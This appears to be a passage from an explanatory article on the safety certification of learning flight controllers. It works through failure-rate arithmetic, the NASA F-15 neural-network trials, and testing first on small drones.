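This arithmetic applies equally to fixed policies and conventional software. Manufacturers show that an airliner meets the target by combining analysis, tests of individual parts and backups that fail independently, not by flying it for billions of hours. The billion-hour target therefore doesn't rule out learning by itself, but it makes the safety case depend on analysis, which is much easier when the controller does not change.

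The target is easier to approach if the learner takes over only after a failure that defeats the normal controller. The fixed controller then flies nearly all the time, and its test results still apply. Suppose such failures occur once in 10 million hours and would otherwise always be fatal. A learning controller that saves the aircraft 99% of the time would reduce the fatal rate to

1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion hours.

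About 300 trials without a failure would support the 99% figure, if the trials resembled real emergencies. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control* describes a step NASA took toward such trials in 2006, when a neural network learned in real time aboard a modified F-15 while the flight control system simulated aerodynamic failures.

Success rates so far are well short of 99%. The Citation's controller met its loose criteria in 29 of 36 trials, although failing those criteria is much less serious than crashing. The software that detects the emergency has to be reliable too. If it activated the learner by mistake once every 10,000 hours, and the learner crashed a healthy aircraft 1% of those times, these mistakes would cause one crash per million hours, ten times the rate of the failures the learner was supposed to handle.

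The FAA recommends gaining experience first on experimental aircraft and small uncrewed ones, where society accepts more risk. If the acceptable rate of losing control of a small drone were one in 10,000 hours, 30,000 hours without a loss would be enough to show that the drone meets that rate. A hundred drones could reach that total by flying 300 hours each. Those hours would not count toward the 3 billion needed for an airliner, which has different dynamics and faults. But engineers could use them to study how learning controllers fail and whether monitors catch the failures in time.
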